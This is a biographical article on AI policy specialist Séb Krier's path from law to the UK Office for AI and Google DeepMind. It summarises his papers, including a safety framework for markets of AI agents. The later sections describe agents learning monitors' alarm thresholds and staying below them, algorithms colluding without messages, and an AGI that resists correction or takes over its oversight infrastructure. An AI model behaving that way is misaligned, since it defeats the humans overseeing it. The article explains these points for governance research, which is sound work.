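# Séb Krier: career from the UK Office for Artificial Intelligence to Google DeepMind

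## Who Séb Krier is, and how he moved from law to AI policy

Sébastien Krier, who goes by Séb or Seb, works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He studied and practised law, and joined the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2018. He later worked as a researcher at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center before moving to DeepMind.

Many people come across Krier on X, where he posts as @sebkrier, or on podcasts. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin interviewed him in 2026 for their podcast Justified Posteriors, in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. Benzell opened by calling himself only "the number two biggest fan" of Krier, after Tyler Cowen, the economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution and has featured Krier there. Krier's best-known essay is probably *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, named after Ronald Coase,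 an economist who studied how the cost of making deals shapes an economy. The essay proposes that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps on someone's behalf) could strike bargains that people now find too much trouble. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a trial that gives personal agents to people attending a village-style gathering. The trial's organisers count Krier's essay among their inspirations. Krier publishes his essays and gives interviews in a personal capacity, not as a spokesman for DeepMind.

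### AI policy work and its vocabulary

People in government AI policy jobs work out what rules should apply to AI and how the state itself should use it. For example, the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) gives public bodies guidelines on buying AI systems. Fellows from the Office for AI worked on the guidelines with Forum staff and people from Deloitte and Salesforce.

Krier works in policy development, which means working out what a company's position should be, for example on who should be liable when an AI agent causes damage. Other policy staff deal mainly with people outside the company. Martin Signoux, OpenAI's AI policy lead for Europe, works with policymakers and regulators, according to *Martin Signoux*, AIDAQ's speaker page for a Berlin event.

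Krier works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he found most definitions unsatisfactory. Some people define AGI by its effect on the economy or society, but he objects that a system would then stop being AGI if a government banned it. Others would require an AI to earn a million dollars, which struck him as odd because most humans don't. He prefers DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's definition of AGI as a system that can do most of the cognitive tasks that people typically do.

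Krier said AI did not yet meet that standard. A new employee becomes valuable by learning the job, and he thought AI systems lacked this ability to keep learning. He also thought they would struggle to make a track in music production software, and that they were better at recombining ideas than at coming up with new ones. Fradkin objected to the last point, saying that nobody has a good benchmark for creativity and that a language model already writes a more entertaining poem than a random person would. He suggested that Krier might just be raising his standard as AI improved. Krier conceded this was partly fair. His list of gaps describes the systems he was using in 2026, and it will become outdated much faster than the definition.

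One of his job titles is Frontier Policy Development Lead. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count as frontier changes every few months.

Krier dislikes the word "alignment", which means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. He says people call a system misaligned whenever it produces something they object to, without having written down beforehand what aligned behaviour would be. He suggested "instruction following" or "intent following" instead. When Benzell brought up stories in which a wish is granted literally and ruins the person who made it, Krier agreed that "intent following" was closer to what he meant. That term does not settle what to do about users with bad intent, a problem he would leave to laws, norms and other safeguards outside the model.

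### What the biographies contain

The outline of Krier's career comes mostly from short biographies on the websites of organisations that have hosted him. The three most important are *Séb Krier*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University; *Sebastien Krier (Seb)*, from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newer researchers with mentors in AI safety and governance, where Krier has been a mentor; and *Séb Krier*, from the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that supports work on emerging technology.

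The Knight, MATS and Foresight biographies all say that Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind, previously worked at the Office for AI, and has a background in law. They agree on little else, mainly because each omits details that the others include. Only Knight and MATS list his two degrees, in law from King's College London and a Master of Public Administration (MPA) from University College London (UCL). Only MATS and Foresight mention the law firms and Stanford. Knight and Foresight give his title at the Office for AI as head of regulation. MATS omits the title but gives the only date in the three biographies, 2018, as the year he began working in AI policy there.

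According to the Knight biography, Krier led "the world's first comprehensive review of AI in the public sector" while at the Office. He also represented the United Kingdom at the European Commission, the World Economic Forum, the OECD and the Digital Nations, a group of governments that cooperate on digital services. The biography describes his MPA as being about technology and social impact. These details appear only in that biography.

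A fourth biography, from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust (JRCT), a British Quaker foundation, says Krier joined the Office for AI in 2018 as a policy advisor. This confirms the MATS date and suggests that he became head of regulation some time after he arrived. The JRCT biography also says he worked as an independent consultant on AI policy, regulation and strategy before Stanford. The MATS biography says more vaguely that he advised "various governments and organizations", presumably in the same period.

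Where these biographies agree, they probably amount to one account by Krier, so their agreement should carry less weight than agreement among four separate sources normally would. Organisations usually ask speakers and mentors to send in their own biographies, and a small spelling difference suggests that Krier did so. Stanford spells the name of its institute "Center", but MATS, Foresight and JRCT all write "Centre", and two of those three are American organisations with no reason of their own to use the British spelling. The most likely explanation is that all three used a text Krier wrote himself. That is not suspicious, and a false claim to have worked at Stanford or in Whitehall would be easy to expose.

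The four biographies give no year for either of his degrees, his time at either law firm, his departure from the Office for AI, his time at Stanford or his arrival at DeepMind. Interviews add a few dates. The earliest firm date for him at Google DeepMind is 15 November 2024, when The Trajectory's *Keeping a Pulse on AGI's Takeoff* (2024) came out. Its host, Daniel Faggella, introduced him as working in "Policy Development and Strategy". He must have started earlier, and may have been there before April 2023, when DeepMind became Google DeepMind, because the JRCT biography calls him an "international policy manager" at "DeepMind". This is only a hint, since people still use the short name.

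| Date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | Law degree, King's College London | Knight First Amendment Institute, MATS |
| Undated | Legal practice, including Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner | MATS, Foresight Institute |
| 2016–2017 | Reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* while working as a lawyer | Benzell and Fradkin |
| Undated | MPA, University College London | Knight First Amendment Institute, MATS |
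| 2018 | Joins the Office for AI, later head of regulation | MATS and JRCT for the year |
| Undated | Independent consultant on AI policy | JRCT |
| Undated | Senior technology policy researcher, Stanford | MATS, Foresight Institute, JRCT |
| By November 2024 | Policy development and strategy, Google DeepMind | The Trajectory |
| 2026 | Policy lead for AGI, Google DeepMind, living in New York | Benzell and Fradkin |

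The MPA's place in this order is a guess. A British master's degree usually takes a year of full-time study, so Krier could have taken it between becoming interested in AI in 2017 and joining the government in 2018. He could equally have taken it before he practised law, or part-time alongside a job.

### Legal practice

Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner are both large international law firms that mainly serve companies. MATS and the Foresight Institute list them in opposite orders, so it is unclear which Krier worked for first, and both use the word "including", so he may have worked for others too. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner was formed in April 2018, when the American firm Bryan Cave merged with Berwin Leighton Paisner of London. Krier entered government that year, so most or all of his time at the firm was probably before the merger, at one of its two predecessors.

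Only JRCT says what kind of law he practised, listing international disputes and human rights. International disputes work at firms of this size generally means litigation and arbitration between parties in different countries. Human rights may have taken up less of his time than the wording suggests, because JRCT funds work on rights and democracy, and a biography for its website would naturally emphasise his human rights work.

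The Knight First Amendment Institute calls him an "attorney", an American term that does not correspond to a single qualification in England, where most practising lawyers are either solicitors or barristers. None of the four biographies gives a date or place of admission to either profession. The names of the firms do not show whether he was admitted, because firms like these also employ trainees and lawyers who qualified abroad. His work as a lawyer is well supported, at least by his own account, but his exact professional status remains unclear.

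### Reading his way out of the law

In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Krier explains the change largely by what he was reading. He grew up in a French-speaking world, and around 2011 he was moving into an English-speaking one and discovering the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. At about the same time, he began reading Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution, and other blogs by economists in the circle around George Mason University in Virginia, where Cowen and Tabarrok teach. He says these had a lasting effect on him. He never became an economist, though he once learned to do regressions by hand.

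When Benzell asked which book had influenced him most, Krier had no ready answer for the present. Ten years earlier, he said, he would have named *On Liberty*, the 1859 essay in which John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others. The influence had not worn off. Earlier in the conversation Benzell had complained of a colleague in a nearby office who did not wash, and asked who should hold the right in such a case, the man who smells or the neighbour who has to smell him. Krier described his own bias as classical liberal, cited the harm principle and sided with the colleague. (Both hosts protested that they would certainly be harmed.)

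Roughly ten years before the interview, he also picked up *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than humans could become impossible to stop or correct, and that its goals need not resemble human ones, because high intelligence can serve almost any goal. Nearly any goal would also give such a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources, so people would have to work out how to control it before building it. Bostrom also worried that rival developers in a race would skimp on safety, so besides engineers, the problem needed people who knew enough about law, institutions and negotiation to get rivals to cooperate.

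Krier drew much the same lesson. He started the book in 2016 or 2017, concluded that AI was going to be important and saw "a need for non-technical work as well". He calls the book "part of the motivation to leave my job as a lawyer" but does not give his other reasons. He was recalling this about a decade later, and people often simplify their reasons in hindsight, but the dates are consistent with his account. He says he got into AI in 2017, and he was in government the following year.

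Alongside Bostrom, Krier mentions *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the comparison with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. Russell's book came out in 2019, after Krier had left the law, so it can only have reinforced a decision he had already made. In their books, Bostrom and Russell both worry that nobody would manage to specify human values precisely enough for a machine. Krier gives the example of a robot that is told to clean a room and puts the baby in the bin. He now thinks this problem has proved easier than he expected, so he disagrees with part of the argument that brought him into the field.

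London was also a good place to make the change. When asked to compare AI in London with AI in New York, where he had recently moved, Krier described the London scene as more academic and more concerned with governance. He attributed this to the links between Oxford, Cambridge and UCL, and to the government's early work on AI. (The published transcript mislabels this answer as Seth Benzell's.) By 2018, the government had an office for AI where a London lawyer could apply to work on the subject without writing code.

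## Regulation work at the UK Office for AI, and research at Stanford

Krier joined the Office for AI in 2018, when it was new. That April, the British government and the AI industry agreed the AI Sector Deal, worth nearly £1 billion, according to the government's *National AI Strategy*. The government created the office to carry out the deal. Two ministries shared it, one responsible for business and the other for digital affairs, culture, media and sport.

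Two other new bodies worked alongside the Office for AI. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2019), a progress report, describes the AI Council as a group of respected figures from universities, industry and the public sector, chaired by Tabitha Goldstaub. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation gave independent advice on using AI and data safely, and its first large reviews included one on bias in algorithms. None of the three could fine a company or ban a product. As head of regulation, Krier would have worked on what the rules should be. Regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which covers data protection law, handled enforcement.

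In 2023 the government moved the Office for AI into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which later absorbed it into its AI policy team.

It is unclear exactly when Krier worked at the Office for AI. Official publications name him as a member of staff in November 2019 and January 2020, but the January credit is for work that finished months earlier, so he could have left by then.

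### The review of AI in government

According to his Knight First Amendment Institute biography, Krier led the "world's first comprehensive review". This must be the Artificial Intelligence for Government Review, which the Chancellor announced in the October 2018 Budget. The Office for AI ran it with the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Cabinet Office team that sets standards for government websites and online services. Faculty, an AI consultancy, also worked on it.

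The review ran from November 2018 to April 2019, according to the ministers' foreword to *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, by the Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence. It aimed to find where AI could have the most impact in government and where investment would pay off best. The UK government published the findings on 10 June 2019 in its *Government Technology Innovation Strategy*. The reviewers thought AI could help with inspections and fraud detection, with analysing large amounts of text to improve services, and with sorting enquiries and rejecting incomplete forms. They also found that departments often overlooked the need for data engineers, who build the databases and pipelines that data scientists depend on. Senior officials needed to better understand what AI could and could not do, and the teams building services wanted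 more specific guidance.

GDS and the Office for AI published that guidance on the same day as the strategy. Krier certainly worked on the review, because the UK government's print edition of the guide, from January 2020, lists "Sébastien A. Krier" at the end as a member of the review's "delivery team". Ten of the twelve people listed were from GDS, and the other two, Krier and Jacob Beswick, were from the Office for AI.

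It is less clear whether he led the review. The names are listed alphabetically, and nobody is marked as leader. A UK government (2019) press release describes GDS and the Office as joint leaders, while the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* says ministers commissioned GDS to deliver the review. Krier may well have led the Office's share of the work, alone or with Beswick, but the biography claims more than that.

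"World's first" is harder to check. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) calls the exercise simply "a cross-government AI adoption review". The strategy applies "first" only to the guide, and only to mean that it was Britain's first. The claim also depends heavily on "comprehensive", since another country could already have studied its own use of AI less thoroughly. The strategy's section on the review is only a few paragraphs long and gives no estimate of savings or list of participating departments, so an outsider cannot easily judge how comprehensive the review was.

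### When to use AI, and how

GDS and the Office wrote the guide for managers who were deciding whether to use AI. They called AI "just another technology tool" and said a simpler one may do the job better. For example, software can read the details off a scanned passport, but an online form that people fill in themselves might be more accurate, cheaper and quicker to build.

The guide has five tests for whether AI suits a task. It also includes a short case study from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which oversees the MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for vehicles in Great Britain. About 66,000 testers carry out 40 million MOTs a year in 23,000 garages, and some do it badly or dishonestly. The DVSA used clustering, a technique that groups similar records, to help give each garage and tester a risk score. The guide does not apply its five tests to this case.

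| Test in the guide | The MOT case |
|---|---|
| The data contain the information you need, even if it is buried | Nobody records fraud as fraud, but it may leave traces, such as a tester who passes almost every car |
| Using the data is ethical and safe | The records concern people's livelihoods, and a wrong score could hurt an honest garage |
| The data are of the right sort for a model to learn from | Clustering needs no labelled examples of past fraud |
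| The task is so large and repetitive that people would struggle | Each tester does about 600 tests a year, far too many for inspectors to read through |
| The result is something a team can act on | The DVSA can send its examiners to the riskiest garages |

The case passes, though the ethical test is the least straightforward. A garage in a poor area probably tests older cars and fails more of them, so a model could flag it even if its testers had done nothing wrong. As a safeguard, the DVSA combined the model's output with information from its daily operations and sent a person to check. Examiners' preparation time for visits fell by half, but the guide gives no figure for whether the agency caught more bad testers.

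A team that decides to go ahead works through three phases. In the first, "discovery", it studies what users need, checks its data and decides whether to build or buy. GDS and the Office warned that discovery takes longer for AI than for other software projects, because nobody knows in advance whether the data will support the idea. Central departments might also need GDS's approval to spend money, and most AI projects counted as "novel", which meant closer scrutiny. The guide suggested building a small trial version and using its results to make the business case.

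In "alpha", the team builds the model. It divides the data into a training set for the model to learn from, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set held back for one final check of the best version. If the team used the test set earlier, it would choose whichever version happened to suit those records and learn little about how the model handles new ones. The team also builds a very simple model as a baseline. For the MOT, that could be a ranking of garages by pass rate. If clustering found no more bad garages than the ranking, the DVSA would not need clustering. A model can be worth having even when it is less accurate than a person, because it can process far more documents or records.

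In beta, the team runs the model on live data inside the service, monitors its performance and retrains it when performance drops. Throughout, the team records who is responsible for each part of the system, since a failure could come from the data, the design, the code or how staff use it.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, helped to write the ethics chapter, which condenses a much longer work by David Leslie. The chapter begins with broad values, such as respecting people's dignity, and then turns to four principles: fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. AI needs its own principles because software cannot be held responsible for what it does. If a program is going to reject job applications, for example, the organisation has to decide beforehand which people will be responsible for those decisions.

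For the MOT score, fairness would mean checking whether some kinds of garage attract visits without good cause. Accountability would mean having a named person responsible for each stage and a log of what the system did. "Sustainability" here mostly means that the system stays accurate and secure, and has little to do with the environment. Keeping it accurate and secure could be hard once dishonest testers work out what raises their score. Transparency would mean being able to tell a garage why it scored badly. The chapter ends with a plan for who checks what, and when. The amount of checking depends on the stakes, so a spam filter needs much less than a model that identifies vulnerable children.

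The Institute for Government, a London think tank, welcomed the fact that ministers were looking ahead at all while Brexit took up so much of their time, in a comment titled *Government's Technology Innovation Strategy reflects political uncertainty*. Most of the guide's advice on managing projects still holds, but its list of what AI cannot do is out of date. In 2019, GDS and the Office wrote that AI generally could not be imaginative or infer context missing from its data. Language models now do both, although Krier still doubted their originality in 2026.

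### Buying AI

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* followed in June 2020. They came out of a World Economic Forum project that also produced the toolkit *AI Procurement in a Box*. The guidelines credit Sabine Gerdon and Stefan Janusz of the Office for AI and David Brambley-Crawshaw of the Cabinet Office, but not Krier, so they are evidence of his colleagues' work rather than his.

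The ten guidelines roughly follow the order of a purchase. If the DVSA had wanted to buy its risk score from a company, it would have started by assembling a team that included data specialists and people who knew the MOT trade, and by checking that its test records were good enough to use. It would then have assessed the likely benefits and harms, with fixed points at which it could still cancel the project.

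When it invited bids, the DVSA would explain that some garages carry out tests badly and that it cannot tell which, and it would let the bidders choose the technique. If a department asks for clustering by name, bidders will offer clustering even if a better technique exists. The DVSA could let bidders see some of its data, provided they all got the same data at the same time.

The guidelines are strictest about "black box" systems, whose workings the buyer cannot follow. The objection is partly about fairness to the public and partly commercial. If only the original supplier understands a system, the department cannot easily hire anyone else to maintain or improve it, so the supplier can charge more. The Office therefore advised departments to make explainability a criterion when choosing a bid, consider independent audits, and settle who would own any new algorithm. It also advised them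 to keep testing the system after signing the contract, train their own staff to use it, and plan for eventually switching it off.

The World Economic Forum toolkit's passage on fraud detection applies well to the MOT case. It describes fraud detection as a well-tested use of AI in government, but a risky one where the data are poor or the system singles out vulnerable groups too often, because a false alarm can cost someone a lot of money.

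### Automated decisions

According to the Knight biography, Krier also "designed policies" on "the oversight of automated decision-making systems". The closest thing in the published record is a short passage in the 2019 guide. It covers decisions made by a computer without human involvement that have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, such as an online system's decision about who gets a business grant. A public body that uses such a system must tell people how the process works and give them a simple way to have a human review the decision and perhaps change it.

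It is difficult to say whether the rules apply to the MOT score. They would clearly apply if the DVSA automatically suspended testers whose score passed some threshold, but an examiner visits first. The score still influences who gets a visit, and the guide advises considering any automated step that significantly affected the final decision, as well as the decision itself.

All of this restates data protection law already in force by mid-2018, so it cannot be a policy Krier designed. He may have written internal advice, as civil servants usually do, but departments seldom publish it. The guide is also out of date on this point, because Parliament loosened the rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

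The procurement guidelines refer British buyers to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a more detailed scheme at the time. It sorts systems into four levels according to their effect on people's rights, health and economic interests and on the environment. The levels range from effects that are brief and easy to reverse to effects that are permanent.

### Representing the UK abroad

The Knight biography lists four bodies at which Krier represented the United Kingdom. The best evidence concerns the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies. In *Hello, World* (November 2019), an OECD introduction to AI for public officials, Berryhill, Kok Heang and colleagues thanked Krier and Farah Hussain of the UK government for insights shared through interviews, discussions and correspondence. This shows that Krier had contact with the OECD, but not that he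 represented the UK there. Edward Teather, a senior policy adviser, appears for the Office on the OECD's list of participants in its expert group on AI. Krier could still have represented the UK at other OECD meetings.

His link to the World Economic Forum is also plausible, because the Forum began its procurement project in November 2018, while he was at the Office, and fellows from the Office worked on it. The toolkit's account of their work includes no names. The claim that he had links to the European Commission and the Digital Nations rests on the Knight biography.

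### Advisory work and Stanford

MATS does not name any of the governments or organisations that Krier advised after leaving the Office. His next post was at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, which studies how technology affects security, democracy and public policy. His biographies list no projects or publications from that post. He must have held it at some point between late 2019 and November 2024, when he was already at Google DeepMind.

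During those years the Center helped to run a competition close to Krier's interests. *Stanford Launches AI Audit Challenge* (Stanford HAI, 2022) announced it in July 2022 on behalf of the Center and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Entrants had to build tools that regulators, journalists or campaigners could use to test AI systems for illegal discrimination. This was a harder version of the black box problem, because a government department can demand explanations from a company before it signs a contract, whereas a journalist usually has to test a system from the outside.

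The idea for the AI Audit Challenge came from workshops held at the University of Toronto in 2021, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New AI Audit Challenge seeks designs for detecting bias in AI systems*. The prizes totaled $71,000. The Rockefeller Foundation provided the money, and its grant record, *The Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University 2021*, lists $109,659 in support over two years.

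Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge* describes the four entries that the judges recognised in 2023. One was HateCheck, a set of more than 36,000 test cases in 11 languages for software that detects hate speech. An average accuracy score can hide such software's failure to detect abuse of one particular group. HateCheck has separate cases for different kinds of hate and for harmless posts that look hateful, so a tester can see where the software fails.

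It is unconfirmed whether Krier had a role in the competition, which Jack Clark, Rob Reich and Marietje Schaake chaired. His name does not appear in the launch announcement or the Schwartz Reisman article, but both mainly list chairs, judges and advisers, so they could easily have left out a staff researcher.

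## What Krier does at Google DeepMind

Krier was at Google DeepMind by November 2024, but his start date does not seem to be public. MATS calls him a "Policy Development & Strategy Manager", the Foresight Institute calls him the "Frontier Policy Development Lead", and Benzell and Fradkin call him the "AGI Policy Dev Lead". The order of these titles is uncertain, but the MATS one is probably the earliest, because it is close to the wording Faggella used in 2024 and because managers more often become leads than the reverse. The change from "frontier" to "AGI" may just be a new label for the same job.

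Papers he co-wrote list him at Google DeepMind in April 2025, December 2025 and May 2026. His position after that is less certain. By October 2026 his X profile no longer mentioned DeepMind, but people edit their profiles for many reasons, and neither he nor the company appears to have announced that he had left. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues were leaving to start their own company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), but nothing links Krier to those departures.

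Krier moved from London to New York shortly before his 2026 interview with Benzell and Fradkin. He told them that New York was not an AI capital, and that he liked being somewhat distant from the industry and not having to discuss AI with everyone he met. He did not say whether he moved for work, though the laws he mentioned when describing his job were all American.

### The daily work

Krier described his job as partly proactive and partly reactive. He and his colleagues pick subjects they expect to matter, such as AI agents, cybersecurity, legal liability and biosecurity, and research them early. The reactive work depends on what legislators do. He mentioned SB 53, a 2025 California law that makes large AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the debate over whether federal law should override state AI laws.

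Krier writes analysis and memos, some of them for executives, and sometimes manages researchers. He also spends a lot of time in meetings, where he explains the technical work to lawyers and policy questions to researchers. He joked that relaying all this information might be why he is so keen on AI agents bargaining on people's behalf.

Fradkin asked how a company as fond of metrics as Google could measure such work. Krier said he did have targets, but less numerical ones, such as developing "a consistent position" on some issue within two or three months. When Benzell suggested a target of ten opinions, Krier replied that the company ideally wants one.

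His team thinks about the next five years or so, which fits what DeepMind's researchers expect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says it is plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. Krier was one of the paper's 23 "core contributors", who are listed alphabetically, so his share of the work is unknown. The paper is mostly about technical methods, but it calls these only half the picture, the other half being good governance.

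### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Krier's example of a policy question was who should be liable for what an AI agent does. He would ask how the systems work, what existing law says, what happens if something goes wrong and which factors are relevant. He did not work through a case, but a hypothetical one would be a small firm's AI purchasing agent ordering 1,000 chairs from a supplier's AI sales agent when the firm needed 100.

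Someone first has to find out how this happened. The firm's manager may have typed the wrong number, the model may have misread it, or the supplier's agent may have tricked the buyer's. Contract law would then determine whether the order binds the firm. A negligence claim would depend on whether somebody had been careless, and a product liability claim on whether the software was defective. Depending on the answers, the party that pays might be the firm, the supplier, the company that built the purchasing agent, or the developer of the underlying model.

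If existing law gives a sensible answer, DeepMind could argue for leaving it alone. If not, Krier's team would have to compare possible new rules. A developer that always had to pay would probably restrict what agents could buy, and users would have less reason to check their orders. If users always paid, the developer would have less reason to fix the fault. The lawyers, researchers and executives would need to agree on a position that still made sense when agents handled much larger purchases.

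Krier's account describes his work much better than his influence. He did not say what position DeepMind reached on liability, how often his advice changed a decision, or what happens when the best rule for the public would cost Google money. Google develops models and sells agents, so it has a financial interest in who pays for their mistakes. Some of what he left out is presumably confidential, and Benzell acknowledged that Krier could not be specific.

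The closest thing to a published answer is research that Krier co-wrote, which is not a statement of company policy. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider harm caused by a chain of agents when no single agent is fully responsible. They point out that company law already deals with a similar problem, because a court can hold a company liable as a single legal entity without working out which employee was to blame. They suggest creating something similar for groups of agents.

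The comparison is useful, but a company has a registered name and usually some assets, while agents that come together for one job may have neither. Other proposals in the paper would help. Every agent would have a verified legal owner, and an agent would put down a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task. If the supplier's agent had cheated, its deposit could go towards the cost of the 900 unwanted chairs.

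### AGI as a patchwork

Krier co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* with four Google DeepMind colleagues and is listed fourth. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system that its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it could first appear in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They call this "patchwork AGI".

They give the example of a financial report. Agent A, which is in charge, asks agent B to find news and company filings, agent C to extract the revenue and profit figures, and agent D to write code that analyses the trends. Agent A then writes the report, which none of the agents could have produced alone. With enough agents, each with different skills and tools, the group might eventually be able to do everything that people routinely do. The example is now out of date, because a single good agent can write such a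 report.

The authors expect patchworks mainly because the best models are expensive and most tasks do not need them. They expect businesses to use cheaper specialist models, with software that sends each task to the right one. Krier made a related argument to Benzell and Fradkin, drawing on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that no central planner could gather all the knowledge scattered through an economy. Much of the knowledge in a business is never written down, so Krier expects software built close to the business to make better use of AI than one giant model designed to meet everyone's needs.

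He also said that people do not need an enormous model for every small question. Benzell gave the example of which toothbrush to buy, and Krier admitted that he had recently asked Opus, a large Anthropic model, about that. This was a joke, but it does count against his point, because most people will not bother to look for a lesser model if the best one is cheap enough.

Fradkin similarly objected that most people who use such agents seem to choose either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Krier answered that these tools already run several sub-agents behind the scenes, and that most legal departments do not use them.

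I think Krier is right that these products are patchworks of a sort, but they are the less worrying sort.

 

When one company assembles the sub-agents, it can test the whole product before selling it. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about agents with different owners that link up without anyone planning or testing the result. Shared standards make such links easier, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. The group's abilities could grow slowly or jump when somebody releases a better program for dividing up the work.

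A patchwork AGI could be hard to notice because nobody would announce its launch. The paper suggests checking whether groups of agents regularly solve problems across many subjects that no member could solve alone, and whether agents settle into stable, closely connected clusters. Some members of a group might be human. The paper still counts such a group as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs.

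The paper's general idea dates back to at least 2019, when the researcher Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services working together than from a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues mainly add a plan for making such a system safe.

In DeepMind's earlier safety paper, Shah and colleagues had set this problem aside. They divided the risks from AI into four areas. Misuse includes a hacker using AI to attack a power grid. Misalignment is when an AI system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. A mistake is when it does harm without realising, for instance by overloading a power line that needed repair. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, so fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside because these often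 call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily create. *Distributional AGI Safety* is partly an attempt to design those institutions.

### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, since any one of them could fail. The first is the design of the market where agents trade services. This market would be a "sandbox", a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside world. In the financial report example, agent B would get its news through an approved gateway instead of searching the open web.

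If agent B also fills a shared database with near-identical summaries, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. The market would therefore charge agent B a fee, which would be high if, say, 95% of its text repeated what was already there. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes people pay for the harm they impose on others. The market would also have circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when activity spikes.

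The second layer is a set of minimum standards for each agent, such as that it resists manipulation and can be shut down. Shutdown is harder in a group because if an overseer stops agent A, the other three may carry on with the work A gave them. The system therefore has to track every task one agent passes to another.

The third layer is monitoring by people and software. Agents may learn where the alarm thresholds are and stay just below them, so the paper proposes keeping some thresholds secret. The fourth layer is outside institutions, including liability law, insurance, safety standards and limits on how much computing power one group can accumulate.

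The paper also describes the difficulties. A market with no outside connections would be the safest but nearly useless, and every connection that lets agents do something valuable is another way for harm to spread outside. People could approve the important actions, but only until there were too many to check. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers paid extra for certified agents. Somebody also has to run the registry and the circuit breakers, and a company, a government or the patchwork AGI itself could take them over.

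Even so, Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch agents' dealings with each other more easily than a model's internal reasoning. That is plausible, but watching may not be enough. They cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating, so an overseer looking for messages between them would have found none.

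### The evidence so far

*Distributional AGI Safety* contains no experiments and says that many of the safeguards still need developing. Tyler Cowen called the paper "some of the most important work of our time" in his Marginal Revolution post *Séb Krier, continued*. The post consists mostly of the paper's abstract and does not explain the praise.

One of the paper's premises, that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than three hours, is already out of date. By late 2026, the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single agents improve, a patchwork becomes less likely to reach AGI first. The safeguards could still be useful, because several separate AGIs would also need rules for dealing with each other.

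Fradkin and Rohit Krishnan have tested part of the idea by having language models bid for work in an auction. Benzell said one result showed that current models are bad at judging their own abilities. This is a serious problem for a patchwork, which depends on each task reaching an agent that can do it. Krier agreed that such markets were not ready. He thought researchers had neglected how well models delegate and work in groups, compared with how clever each one is.

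Krier also brought up an Anthropic trial in which agents bought and sold things for the company's employees. He had only glanced at the study, but he recalled that everyone was happy, even though people with more capable models got better deals and the others did not notice. Fradkin added that the employees were selling things they no longer needed, so they might have been happy just to get rid of them. These losses matter more to anyone designing a market of agents than the participants' happiness does, because people are unlikely to complain about a bad deal they do not notice.

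### Positive alignment and mentoring

Krier is the second of 16 authors on *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). His co-authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Positive Alignment* argues that alignment research concentrates too much on preventing harm. It compares the field to psychology, which focused on illness for most of the twentieth century and only later gave much attention to what makes a life go well. An AI system can pass its safety tests and still flatter its users. The paper calls on developers to choose training data, train models and design tests with human flourishing in mind, while keeping the existing safety work.

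Laukkonen and colleagues share the concern that an AI company should not decide what a good life is, so they would let users and communities choose. One person may want a system that simply follows instructions, while another may want one that holds them to their long-term goals.

Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that if he wanted his colleagues not to dislike him, his agent might tell him to log off Twitter and take a shower. This fits his preference for "intent following", provided that he asked for the help. It is less clear what the agent should do if he then tells it to leave him alone.

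*Positive Alignment* sets out a research programme and does not report a trained system. It suggests that aiming for good behaviour might prevent flattery and similar faults. It supports this partly with studies in which positive psychology reduced people's psychiatric symptoms, but language models may not respond in the same way.

At MATS, Krier and a co-mentor from OpenAI ran a group on coordination between multiple agents. He encouraged economists to apply, especially those who knew game theory or mechanism design, the study of designing rules that lead self-interested participants to a good result. His MATS profile does not list the researchers he supervised or what they produced.

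## Posts on X, essays and the response to them

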